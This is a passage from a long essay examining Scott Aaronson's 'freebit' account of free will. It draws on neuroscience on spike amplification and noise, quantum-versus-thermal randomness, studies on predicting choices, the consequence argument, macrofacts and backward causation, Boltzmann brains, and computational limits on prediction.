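London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested this in living rats. They recorded from the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the cells it connects to. These need not come from the same 28 cells each time. If the neuron connected to 1,400 cells, for example, raising each cell's chance of firing by two percentage points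 would produce 28 extra spikes on average. The team also detected a rise in the surrounding network's firing rate after a single spike.

London and colleagues calculated that such strong amplification must cause random voltage fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in the cortex, which carry no information. To compute reliably, the brain would have to use either firing rates or large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise. They rarely saw such jumps, so they thought the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. This is awkward for Aaronson, because the amplification that might carry a freebit's influence also creates a great deal of noise, and individual spikes tend to have little effect in a system based on average rates.

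Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used patterned light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of six awake mice. They stimulated 54 neurons about 100 to 150 times each, typically adding one to seven spikes, and watched 100 to 300 neighbouring cells. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more than before and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Earlier studies had estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1 per cent of nearby neurons. Software could also identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the other cells, with accuracy well above chance.

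The 15 per cent includes some false positives, since the statistical test would count about 2.5 per cent of cells as responding even if nothing had happened. The effect was also brief, and doubling the number of added spikes increased the response by only about a fifth.

Researchers can't easily add single spikes to a healthy human brain, but they can simulate doing so. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a model of all 34 areas of one hemisphere, with 3.5 million neurons. Adding one spike to the model's visual cortex changed the pattern of spikes in every area in less than 50 milliseconds. However, the researchers counted an area as changed if a single spike appeared or disappeared there, and they warn that the effects may not be visible in the activity of whole populations of neurons.

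Stimulating one neuron can sometimes affect what an animal does. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one cell in the motor cortex produced a whisker movement. Rats can also learn to report the stimulation of one cell in the barrel cortex, though the effect on their responses is weak. The barrel cortex experiments triggered a rapid train of spikes in the cell, a much larger disturbance than one spike, let alone one photon.

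Some parts of the cortex have little noise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in mice as the mice touched objects with their whiskers. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation can be unavoidable: a cell that averages half a spike per touch has to fire on some touches and stay silent on others. In the model by Nolte and colleagues, too, signals from the whiskers briefly overcame the chaos and made some neurons fire at almost exactly the same times in every run. Amplification may therefore be weaker when the senses are driving the brain than when the brain is active without sensory input.

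### Quantum or thermal?

In these experiments, the researchers forced a neuron to fire and then measured what followed. They did not test whether single quantum events ever make neurons fire, and *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) finds little evidence that they generally do. It describes the brain as noisy throughout, which leaves its future open without making any action depend on one particular quantum jump.

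Nolte and colleagues attribute the noise to heat, which constantly jostles the proteins in channels and synapses. O'Donnell and van Rossum also write that thermal agitation drives a channel from one shape to another. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody knows how much of the randomness comes from amplified quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary statistical ones.

*Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology* argues for quantum effects at the synapse. Calcium ions trigger transmitter release by passing through a very narrow channel and travelling to a release site. The channel confines each ion's sideways position, so by the uncertainty principle its sideways speed must be uncertain. The ion's wave function then spreads out beyond the channel, and quantum theory gives only a probability that the ion reaches the site. This argument does not require long-lived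 coherence, because after decoherence the ion could still either reach the site or miss it.

If the channel is a nanometre wide, the uncertainty principle requires a spread in a calcium ion's sideways speed of at least about 0.8 metres per second. At body temperature, heat alone typically gives the ion a sideways speed of about 250 metres per second. By this rough calculation, the ion's thermal motion is about 300 times larger than the spreading that the channel causes. The ion also collides constantly with water molecules on its way.

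But thermal motion may be quantum in origin. When two molecules collide, a small uncertainty in their positions becomes a larger uncertainty in their directions. If each collision multiplied the uncertainty by ten, a thousandth of a molecule's width would grow to a full width after three collisions. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) argues that every successful practical use of probability, including for coin tosses, goes back to quantum fluctuations that physical processes have magnified in this way. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) says the same is likely in the brain, where magnified quantum uncertainty might determine whether someone kicks a ball back or throws it.

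If this is right, the choice between quantum and thermal is partly a false one, and the brain would not be deterministic in any practical sense, which should interest Kane and Balaguer. It doesn't support the case for freebits, though, because a scientist who knows the temperature of the tissue and the structure of a channel can calculate how often the channel will open, whatever the ultimate source of the jostling. *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (2021) describes tunnelling, a more distinctly quantum process in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and cites research suggesting that tunnelling helps to open channels and release transmitter. Chemists can calculate the rate of tunnelling too. A freebit would have to shift the odds of one of these events in a way that no such calculation could reveal.

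### Speed and side effects

Aaronson sets two conditions for his chain from photon to action, the first of which is that it must be fast enough. A photon that altered behaviour only after several days could not help explain a decision made in a few seconds. If the simulations are a good guide, the brain could easily meet this condition, since one spike affects distant areas in a fraction of a second. But changing a decision is harder than changing some spikes, and nobody has measured how long it takes.

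The second condition is that the photon should have few large-scale effects except through the brain. Otherwise, a predictor could learn about the photon by measuring its other effects, without touching the brain. Suppose the photon's state also determined whether a nearby dust grain moved left or right. A camera could record the grain's movement and give the predictor information about the photon that no brain scan could safely reveal.

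The two conditions are connected, because fast amplification makes the second easier to meet, though it doesn't guarantee it. Air is also chaotic, so anything that alters the motion of a few molecules will eventually alter the wind. If the brain takes a week to amplify a photon, the photon's effects outside the brain also have a week to grow. If the brain amplifies it within a second, the predictor has little time to find those effects before the person acts.

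### Brains and weather

Magnifying tiny events might give brains Knightian freedom, but Aaronson argues that the weather, which also magnifies them, is probably unpredictable only in the ordinary way. He imagines a supercomputer that has measured the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows and calculates a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens but would hardly change its probability, because the 23 per cent is already an average over a huge number of possible histories.

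Aaronson thinks brains may differ from the weather, where one butterfly won't alter how often thunderstorms happen, because brains seem balanced between order and chaos. A neuron fires when its input passes a threshold, so most molecular changes make no difference, but a few make a critical neuron fire. A single freebit could then change the probability of an action, not merely which action occurs. He adds that the effects in a brain can be irreversible, since one neuron might lead someone into a decision that changes the rest of her life.

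The first argument leaves out the noise that London and colleagues reported. With that noise, a freebit would have little influence over whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron's average voltage is exactly at its threshold, and noise makes the voltage vary by about 3 millivolts, so that the neuron fires half the time. An extra push of 0.1 millivolts would raise its chance of firing only from 50 to about 51.3 per cent. Suppose also that a freebit determines whether the push happens, and that the probability of the push could be anything from 2 to 98 per cent. A predictor who assumed 50 per cent would be wrong about the neuron's chance of firing by less than one percentage point.

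A defender could answer that many freebits might push in the same direction. Independent random pushes tend to cancel, but if nobody can assign odds to the freebits, we can't assume they will cancel. A hundred of them might then shift the odds substantially. This answer is fair, but it gives up the claim that one freebit might be enough.

Irreversibility doesn't separate brains from weather either, because lightning can burn down a forest or kill somebody. Lasting consequences also don't make the odds unknowable. If an engineer wires a radium atom to a bomb, a single decay can kill many people, but a physicist can calculate the chance that the atom will decay today.

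Simulations could test Aaronson's claim more directly. The two studies that added one spike to a simulated cortex compared single histories, which shows that the brain has a butterfly effect but not that the odds change. To test the odds, researchers would have to run a model thousands of times with the extra spike and thousands without it, with the noise on, and compare how often it reached each decision. The experiments on living animals come closer because they averaged over repeated trials. They show that a neuron's spikes can briefly change the odds that its neighbours fire, and that a train of spikes can slightly change the odds of a response. Nobody has shown such an effect for a single molecular event, in a brain or in the weather.

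### Microtubules

The best-known theory of quantum effects in the brain, orchestrated objective reduction, requires much stronger assumptions. In the 1990s, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness depends on microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. Penrose had already argued from Gödel's theorem that human understanding goes beyond computation. According to the theory, large numbers of tubulins enter a shared superposition, gravity makes it collapse, and each collapse produces a moment of experience.

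Penrose's formula for the time before collapse is

τ ≈ ħ ÷ E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of matter in the superposition. Larger superpositions have more of this energy and collapse sooner. For a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which would match a common brain rhythm, E must be about 4 × 10^−33 joules. That is roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. The superposition would have to survive for the full 25 milliseconds among molecules with vastly more energy than this.

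The physicist Max Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated that a microtubule could stay in a superposition for about 10^−13 seconds, and that a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing for about 10^−20 seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had assumed a much wider separation between the two superposed arrangements than their theory does. Their corrected figure was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. That is still at least 250 times too short for their theory, and they suggested that ordered water and a protective gel around the microtubules might make up the difference.

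Babcock and colleagues (2024) later reported evidence that networks of light-absorbing units in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a quantum effect. The excited states involved typically last for billionths of a second or less. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but a purely classical role would explain the result equally well.

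An experiment has also cast doubt on the theory's account of collapse. In some versions of gravitational collapse, charged particles should give off faint radiation. Physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for this radiation and did not find it. Derakhshani and colleagues (2022) concluded that the simplest version of the microtubule theory is highly implausible, though versions without the radiation remain possible.

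Aaronson's freebit proposal assumes that quantum mechanics is correct as it stands, and needs only a brief quantum event that the brain then magnifies. Tegmark's figures would not rule this out, but they mean that a freebit could not last long in warm tissue before the brain used it.

### How well can anyone predict a choice?

In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flick a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while he recorded the electrical activity of their brains. A slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, started before the volunteers said they had become aware of wanting to move. Aaronson puts its start at up to a second and a half before the movement. Many people concluded that the brain makes a decision before the person is conscious of it.

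Libet looked only at brain activity before movements that had happened, so his recordings couldn't show how often the same signal appeared without a movement, or how well it predicts one. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation of the signal. In their model, a weak urge to move combines with random fluctuations in the brain, and a movement begins when the total crosses a threshold. Averaging the activity before many such movements produces a gradual rise, even though the brain made no decision when the rise began. Similarly, if someone averaged share prices over the days before each first reached £100, the average would climb, although nothing had fixed the outcome in advance.

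The team tested the model by interrupting volunteers with a click at random times and telling them to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift in voltage like the readiness potential, as if the fluctuations were already near the threshold. If the model is right, noise in the brain influences when people act, but the experiment does not show whether that noise is thermal, quantum or Knightian.

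A later experiment by Soon and colleagues used brain scans to try to predict which of two buttons a person would press. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, four or more seconds in advance, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that did better without a scanner. People typed G or H in any order they liked, and the program looked for patterns in what they had typed. If someone had usually followed GGGH with another G, it predicted G the next time they typed GGGH. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time, because people are bad at behaving randomly.

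The gap between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy is bigger than it looks. In information theory, a forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time about an even choice has about 3 per cent of the information needed to be certain of the answer, while one who is right 70 per cent of the time has about 12 per cent. However, the two tasks were different. Soon and colleagues also left long gaps between presses and argued that patterns from one press to the next could not explain their result. Aaronson would like to see predictions from scans compared directly with those of a good learning program given only the earlier presses.

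Learning programs have improved a great deal since then. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for that task. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64 per cent to the option a person chose, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models. These were mostly simple laboratory tasks, with the options laid out in advance.

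We should expect people to be partly predictable. Aaronson points out that otherwise advertisers would have nothing to exploit, and nobody would have a stable character. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will have for dinner and which socks they will wear, but regularly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives. He thinks such a machine would make most people feel only slightly less free. As evidence of unpredictability, he cites the failure of investors and intelligence analysts to foresee what people will do. This is weak evidence for freebits, because forecasters also fail when a system is merely complicated and they know too little about it.

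A score of 70 per cent could arise in several ways. One woman might choose tea with a fixed probability of 0.7 every morning, by ordinary quantum chance, and so be mechanistic even though no forecaster could do better. Another woman's choices might follow entirely from the strengths of her synapses, so that a better scan would raise the score to 100 per cent. A third woman's odds might shift from day to day with her freebits and average 0.7. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to see whether the score kept rising as their scans improved and, if it stopped, whether the remaining errors occurred at the rate expected from known physical noise.

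## Present choices, the early universe and the arrow of time

Suppose a freebit made a woman order coffee instead of tea. The freebit's state goes back to the early universe, and she had no more control over that state than over the laws of physics. Her order would be unpredictable, but it still wouldn't seem to be up to her.

### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this worry its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If we take the past to be the age of the dinosaurs, as Aaronson does, the argument runs:

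1. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world 100 million years ago, together with the laws of nature, fixes what everybody does today.
2. Nobody today has any choice about what that state was.
3. Nobody has any choice about what the laws are.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do today.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

Quantum chance makes little difference. If it exists, the early state of the universe would fix only the odds of what the woman orders, but she has no choice about those odds either.

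Van Inwagen originally relied on a faulty rule of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* explains, the rule implied that if nobody has a choice about each of two facts, nobody has a choice about the two together. A fair coin that nobody tossed is a counterexample. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. But somebody could have tossed it, so they did have a choice about its landing neither way. Van Inwagen accepted this and avoided the counterexample by redefining "no choice" to mean that nobody could do anything that might make the fact false.

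Aaronson accepts the logic but denies at least part of the second premise. He agrees that nobody can now affect whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone, but doubts that the same is true of the quantum state of a photon that struck the dinosaur's tail. Many pasts that differ only in such details would have left the same fossils and stones. A choice today might help select which of those pasts was the real one. The philosopher John Fischer calls this position *multiple-pasts compatibilism*.

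### Freedom from the inside out

Carl Hoefer, a philosopher of physics, had challenged the same premise in a 2002 paper, "Freedom from the Inside Out". His idea relies on the basic laws of physics working in both directions of time. If a clock's hand jumps forward five hours each day and points to 3 today, it pointed to 10 yesterday and will point to 8 tomorrow. Its position on any one day fixes its position on every other day. The known laws are reversible in much the same way, provided that physicists also swap left with right and matter with antimatter.

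This suggests picturing the world as a *block universe*, in which past, present and future events all exist and time is one of four dimensions. Relativity strengthens the case for this picture, because people moving relative to each other disagree about what is happening now in distant places. For a galaxy a billion light years away, "now" can differ by about five years between someone walking down a street and someone sitting beside it.

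Dumitrescu (2023), in *Freedom vs. Eternalism*, quotes Hoefer's claim that the threat to free will comes from an "unholy marriage of deterministic physics with our A-series view of time". The A-series is the everyday picture in which events are first future, then present, then past. On that picture, we assume that the past determines our actions and never ask why our actions don't equally determine the past. In a block universe, the laws connect every moment with every other and give none of them priority. Hoefer concludes that we may treat our actions as "primary explainers" that partly determine both earlier and later events.

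Cristi Stoica, a physicist, arrived at a similar idea independently in 2008. In *Freedom in the many-worlds interpretation*, Stoica (2022) suggests that the initial conditions of a deterministic universe may not be complete from the start, as if God had left some of them blank for our choices to fill in later. In *The post-determined block universe* (2019), he credits Hoefer with the view that we are free to make choices that affect the initial conditions. The passage from Hoefer that Aaronson quotes makes a weaker claim, that physics merely permits us to see our actions this way. Stoica's version is also harder to make sense of, because the beginning of the universe is a single moment, and it can't be incomplete at first and complete later unless there is a second kind of time in which it changes.

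Dumitrescu accepts the block universe but objects that it leads to a kind of fatalism. If tomorrow's tea order already exists in the block, it is hard to see how the woman could do otherwise. This is a problem for anyone who believes in a block universe and defines freedom as the ability to do otherwise, whichever way they think explanation runs.

The block universe may also remove too much causation. Aaronson points out that if the equations contain no causal arrows, "she ordered tea because she wanted to" is as meaningless as "she ordered tea because of the universe's earlier state". Pernu (2017), in *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, separates the question of whether the will is free from whether it has any effects. Taking causes out of physics might help with freedom, but it would put the will's effects in doubt. Hoefer has to restore some causal arrows and justify his choice of them.

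In *"Freedom from the Inside Out": Revisited*, Hoefer (2025) reports that most of the time he no longer believes in the block universe and believes instead that time passes. He still thinks that human action is often free, and tries to adapt his idea to a world in which explanation isn't fully symmetrical in time.

### Why causes come first

If anyone may treat later events as causes of earlier ones, there seems to be no limit to what they can claim. Someone could say that the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago because otherwise he might not have gone bowling today.

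The usual explanation of why causes come before their effects depends on the growth of entropy since the Big Bang. Making a reliable record nearly always increases entropy. When a dinosaur steps in wet mud, for instance, the mud warms very slightly as it takes the print. To say that one event caused another, people must be able to record the first and then the second, which is possible only if the first happened closer to the Big Bang. In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, the philosopher Barry Loewer (2020) uses a related idea against the consequence argument. He draws on an account of statistical mechanics that aims to explain the directions of causation, knowledge and influence together.

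Dumitrescu reports that Jason Brennan raised the asymmetry of causation as an objection to Hoefer. In *Free Will in the Block Universe* (2007), Brennan suggested that Hoefer should make the stronger claim that people have widespread effects on the past at the scale of everyday objects. Aaronson makes a much weaker claim, allowing backward causal arrows only where entropy isn't increasing. In practice, this limits them to tiny, isolated systems that evolve reversibly, such as an undisturbed photon of the cosmic microwave background. If a photon's polarisation turns by 30 degrees on its way and arrives at 50 degrees, it set out at 20 degrees. Either angle determines the other, and the journey leaves no record. A present decision to go bowling can't explain the dinosaurs' extinction, because the extinction left many records.

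Aaronson's restriction covers the photon's journey, but that journey ends before the woman decides. Her brain must still amplify the photon's effect, which increases entropy, so the usual account should apply to that stage, with causation running from the photon to the decision. Aaronson could answer that the usual account requires a record of the cause, and nobody could have recorded the photon's state before her brain absorbed it. Even so, the absence of forward causation would not by itself be a reason to think that her decision caused the photon's earlier state.

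### Keeping causes out of loops

Backward arrows could also make a history contradict itself, a difficulty that Hoefer calls the harmonisation problem. Suppose the woman orders tea, and this makes an earlier photon vertically polarised. Suppose also that a vertical photon lights a "no tea" sign in the café, and that the sign prevents her from ordering tea:

```
EARLIER                                        LATER

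photon vertical --->  "no tea" sign  --X-->  tea order
      ^                                          |
      |__________________________________________|

--->  causes        --X-->  prevents
```

If she orders tea, she can't order tea, as in stories about time travellers who kill their own grandfathers.

Aaronson avoids such loops by distinguishing two kinds of fact. A *macrofact* is one that a suitable device could have learned without significantly disturbing the system. Nobody needs to have actually learned it. Whether a stegosaurus kicked a certain rock 150 million years ago is a macrofact even if every trace has gone. A *microfact* concerns a quantum state that has not decohered, so that trying to learn it might have altered it. The polarisation of a particular background photon is an example. He then adds two rules:

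1. A backward arrow may point only to a microfact, never to a macrofact.
2. If a later fact causes a microfact, nothing else causes that microfact, and the microfact causes nothing.

The second rule removes the arrow from the photon to the sign, leaving this:

```
EARLIER                                        LATER

photon vertical  <---  tea order  --->  cup on table
  (microfact)         (macrofact)       (macrofact)
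```

Every backward arrow now stops at a microfact. A loop would need an arrow leading forward again from that microfact, so no loop can form.

Suppose a computer on Pluto holds a scan of the woman's brain good enough to predict all her choices. Hoefer's perspective seems to allow her decision to explain the contents of the computer's memory, but the first rule forbids this because the memory is a macrofact that existed before she decided. In Aaronson's terms, the scan's success would show that she was mechanistic.

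### How well the rules are supported

Aaronson admits that he imposes the first rule "by fiat". He regards it as part of any scientific outlook, though physicists might have to revise it if they discovered real loops in time.

He does argue for the second, using the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state but not a macrofact. If a photon's state influenced the woman's decision and also lit the sign by a separate route, her brain and the sign would each have measured the same unknown state independently, which would require a copy of it.

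But the theorem allows a single measurement to have many effects. A detector could measure the photon once and send the result to both the sign and the woman's brain. The detector's reading would then be the first macrofact in the chain. By the second rule, if her tea order caused the photon's state, that state couldn't also cause the reading. So the backward arrow must start from the reading, and her order is only one of the reading's later effects.

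Something similar would happen inside her head. In Aaronson's chain from photon to action, the photon's first large-scale effect is to make one nerve cell fire. Whether the cell fired is a macrofact, so under the first rule her order cannot explain it. At most, the firing explains the photon's state and then helps to cause her decision in the ordinary way. A defender can reply that a decision takes time and that the firing is part of it. This is reasonable if the cell fires while she is choosing between tea and coffee, but less so if it fires before she has begun to think about drinks.

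Aaronson's account also has a gap where the second rule matters most. If the photon's state leads only to one macrofact, each could cause the other in a harmless two-step loop. Aaronson rules this out purely by convention: the later macrofact causes the earlier microfact, not the reverse. But someone who accepts the consequence argument would draw that arrow the other way, and no experiment could prove them wrong. The rules show that backward arrows need not lead to contradictions, but they don't show that any such arrows exist.

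### Does a choice select its past?

Any determinist who says that the woman who ordered tea could have ordered coffee has to accept something odd, which is that if she had, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. David Lewis thought the laws would have been very slightly different, so that a tiny "miracle" in her brain shortly before her decision led her to order coffee. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different, all the way back. The differences can be minute, because in our best deterministic theories states that start close together stay close for a while. If differences double every day, two histories that are a millimetre apart today were less than a trillionth of a millimetre apart 40 days ago.

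This doesn't give anyone power over the past. Lewis distinguished "if I had raised my hand, the past would have been different" from "if I had raised my hand, I would have *caused* the past to be different". A compatibilist who keeps the laws fixed needs only the first claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the consequence argument refutes compatibilism only if compatibilists are committed to the second. Aaronson's suggestion that choices may select a past could mean either. If he means the first, he adds little to what Dorr already says about ordinary determinism. The second would be new, but it depends on the convention about which way to draw the arrow.

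"Select" is also too strong a word for what a measurement does. Take the earlier freebit, whose amplitudes were 0.6 and either 0.8 or −0.8, and suppose that the woman orders coffee if measuring it gives plus. If she orders coffee, either state could have led to this, though the chance was 98 per cent with the first and 2 per cent with the second. Someone who thought the two states equally likely beforehand should now be 98 per cent confident of the first, while someone who gave it only a 1 per cent chance should now give it 33 per cent. Her order is evidence about the early universe, just as a footprint is evidence about a dinosaur, but it does not select what the early universe was like.

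Selection makes no difference to the scanner either. The scanner fails in the same way whether the photon's state was already there and nobody could have learned it, or her choice somehow settled that state afterwards. Aaronson's preference for asking about prediction is sensible, but it doesn't weaken the consequence argument, because an incompatibilist who worries that the distant past controls her won't feel any freer on hearing that nobody can find out how it does.

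### The line between macrofacts and microfacts

A rock's position is clearly a macrofact and a single photon's polarisation is clearly a microfact, but many cases fall in between, and Aaronson admits he doesn't know exactly where the line is. Theories like Penrose's, in which quantum states collapse by themselves, would supply a line, but he finds them ad hoc and notes that they tend to have technical problems, such as small violations of the conservation of energy. Another possibility is that facts are "macro" to different degrees, and that the more macro a fact is, the more "effort of will" it takes to affect it backwards in time, though he offers no way to measure this effort.

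He prefers to draw the line using cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that escapes far enough into space can never return. When the woman orders tea, light bouncing off her and the café carries traces of the event away. Once some of these traces are beyond recovery, nobody could gather them all and undo the event, even in principle. This proposal defines a macrofact as any fact whose traces are already spreading outwards in this way, and it needs no change to quantum mechanics.

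It has some very odd results, which Aaronson accepts for want of a better alternative:

- If someone surrounded the solar system with a perfectly reflecting wall, the light would come back, and there would no longer be any macrofacts inside.
- A universe with a reflecting boundary of its own, which physicists call anti-de Sitter space, would contain no macrofacts at all.
- There would be few or none inside a black hole. A black hole as heavy as the sun would take about 10^67 years to evaporate, which gives an outside observer plenty of time to collect most of the radiation.

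Whether something is a macrofact now also depends on what could happen in the remote future. If engineers might build the wall next year, it is unclear whether this morning's breakfast is a macrofact yet.

The reflecting wall also makes the cosmological definition of a macrofact conflict with the original one. A camera inside the wall could still have filmed the stegosaurus without disturbing it, so the kick remains a macrofact by the original definition. Under the cosmological definition, the kick is no longer a macrofact and the first rule would not protect it from backward causes, so someone inside the wall could claim that his going bowling caused the stegosaurus to kick the rock. The original definition seems better for questions about prediction, because a wall beyond Neptune wouldn't stop a scanner in the next room from reading a woman's synapses.

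### A limited supply of freebits

The brain uses up a freebit by amplifying it, which turns it into a macrofact that anyone can copy. Freebits have to come from the early universe, so nobody can make new ones and the supply may be finite. The expansion of the universe limits the region that any observer can ever see. According to the *holographic principle*, which physicists derived from work on black holes and quantum gravity, the information in a region can't exceed an amount proportional to its surface area. Together, these limits mean that the observable universe can contain at most about 10^122 bits in total, and therefore no more than that many freebits.

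If each free decision uses at least one freebit, people can make only finitely many free decisions. Ten billion people making one such decision every second would take more than 10^104 years to reach that limit. Aaronson adds that the growth of entropy already limits the observable universe to about 10^122 interesting events of any kind. But this figure is only an upper limit, and the actual number of freebits could be far smaller, or zero.

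### Boltzmann brains

Aaronson thinks the running out of freebits might solve a puzzle in cosmology. If the universe expands for ever, it will eventually contain only thin, cold radiation in thermal equilibrium. Particles will still come together by chance now and then. The probability that a given arrangement forms at a particular time and place is roughly 1/e^S, where S is its entropy, so each extra unit of entropy makes it about 2.7 times less likely. The probability for a brain is extremely small, but in endless time even events this unlikely happen infinitely often. Some of these brains would briefly have exactly the memories and experiences of a woman sitting in a café. Cosmologists call these brains *Boltzmann brains*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

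A universe like this would contain infinitely many such brains for every person who evolved on a planet. Anyone with the woman's experiences would then seem almost certain to be a Boltzmann brain, which has been a problem for several cosmological theories.

Aaronson's solution needs both the freebit picture and the assumption that only a system with Knightian freedom counts as an observer. By the time the universe reaches equilibrium, it has lost every detail of its initial state, and no freebits remain. Nothing left over from the Big Bang could make a Boltzmann brain think one thought instead of another, so it would not be free and would not count as an observer. The woman could therefore leave it out when working out who she is likely to be.

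He concedes that some people will find this solution worse than the puzzle. It depends almost entirely on the extra assumption, and the only support for that assumption here is that it removes the puzzle. The assumption also gives the woman no way to check whether she is a Boltzmann brain, because a Boltzmann brain with her memories would remember reading the same argument and feel equally sure that it had freebits.

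## What computational complexity says about predicting an agent

Freebits would protect a person from prediction by hiding part of her physical state from a scanner. Suppose instead that Bob's brain is an ordinary deterministic computer, and that Alice has read every bit of it and knows everything he is about to see and hear. To predict him, she only has to calculate what he will do. Several authors have argued that limits on calculation might make even a deterministic agent unpredictable, without any quantum effects.

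### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose Bob likes to be contrary. If Alice tells him that he will order tea, he orders coffee, and if she tells him that he will order coffee, he orders tea. Even if she knows exactly how he will react to each prediction, she can't tell him one that will come true.

Alice can sometimes predict Bob correctly by announcing odds. Suppose she announces a probability p that he will order tea, and he responds by ordering tea with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 50 per cent is then correct. More generally, some announcement will be correct if small changes in p produce only small changes in the probability that Bob orders tea. But he can make every announcement wrong by switching abruptly, ordering coffee whenever she announces 50 per cent or more and tea whenever she announces less.

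Aaronson gives this little weight, because Alice can keep her forecast from Bob until he has ordered, either by putting it in a sealed envelope or by sending it encrypted and withholding the key. If she could reliably predict his orders, Aaronson thinks, it would change Bob's view of himself just as radically as hearing the forecasts in advance. In a 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson imagines an envelope that contains the exact paper someone is about to write. If the brain uses quantum chance, the envelope would instead contain a program that draws papers from the same probability distribution as the author, and many trials would show whether its probabilities were right.

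The envelope seems a complete answer to this particular argument. Bob can defy a forecast only if he hears it.

### Why agents cannot foresee their own decisions

Bob can't hide a prediction from himself, so he might still be unable to predict his own choices. The physicist Seth Lloyd developed this idea in "A Turing test for free will" (2012), using two results from the theory of computation.

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. If a forecasting program could examine any other program and correctly report whether it will answer yes, answer no or run for ever, a programmer could write a second program that runs the forecaster on its own code and then contradicts the forecast. The second program would answer no if the forecast is yes, and yes if the forecast is no or "runs for ever". Every possible forecast about this program would be wrong, so no such forecaster exists.

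Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports a result by Elliot Glazer about Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing used in his proof. The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle how long even a machine with only 230 internal states can run before it stops, if it ever does. But the result concerns machines with unlimited time, and Bob has to order before the café closes. Alice can run a copy of his program until closing time and see what it does.

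Lloyd therefore also used the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, and its proof uses the same trick. Suppose a forecaster could take any program that decides within a million steps and report its decision in half a million. A program could then run the forecaster on itself and use the remaining half a million steps to do the opposite of the forecast. So no general method can forecast decisions much faster than the programs make them.

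These theorems concern methods that work for every program, so Bob can still know that he will have toast tomorrow, as he always does. But they suggest that an agent who reasons about itself will often have no quicker way to learn what it will decide than to decide. Lloyd argued that this creates the *impression* of free will, whether or not the world is deterministic. This plausibly explains why choices feel open, even if somebody else could know how they will turn out.

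Aaronson replies that Alice isn't Bob, and that she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. For example, there is a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps. If n is a million, Bob's program takes 10^12 steps and, by this formula, Alice's takes only about 0.14 per cent more. The formula ignores constant factors, and her program would actually take more steps than that. The standard way of simulating one Turing machine on another multiplies the time by roughly its logarithm, which is about 40 here. Alice could make up for that with a processor fifty times as fast as Bob's. Aaronson adds that her forecasts seem a bigger threat to Bob's free will than his own forecasts would be.

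Alice and Bob can't both have this advantage. If each learns the other's forecast and then does the opposite, at least one of them will be wrong. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, notes that David Wolpert proved that devices inside a universe face limits of this general kind, whatever its laws are. So no universe can contain a device that predicts everything in it, including other devices like itself. These limits don't prevent Alice from predicting Bob if she has the faster machine.

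### Computations without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a different source of unpredictability, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its later states much faster than by working through the steps. A counter that starts at zero and adds 7 at every step lacks this property, because a single multiplication gives its value after a billion steps.

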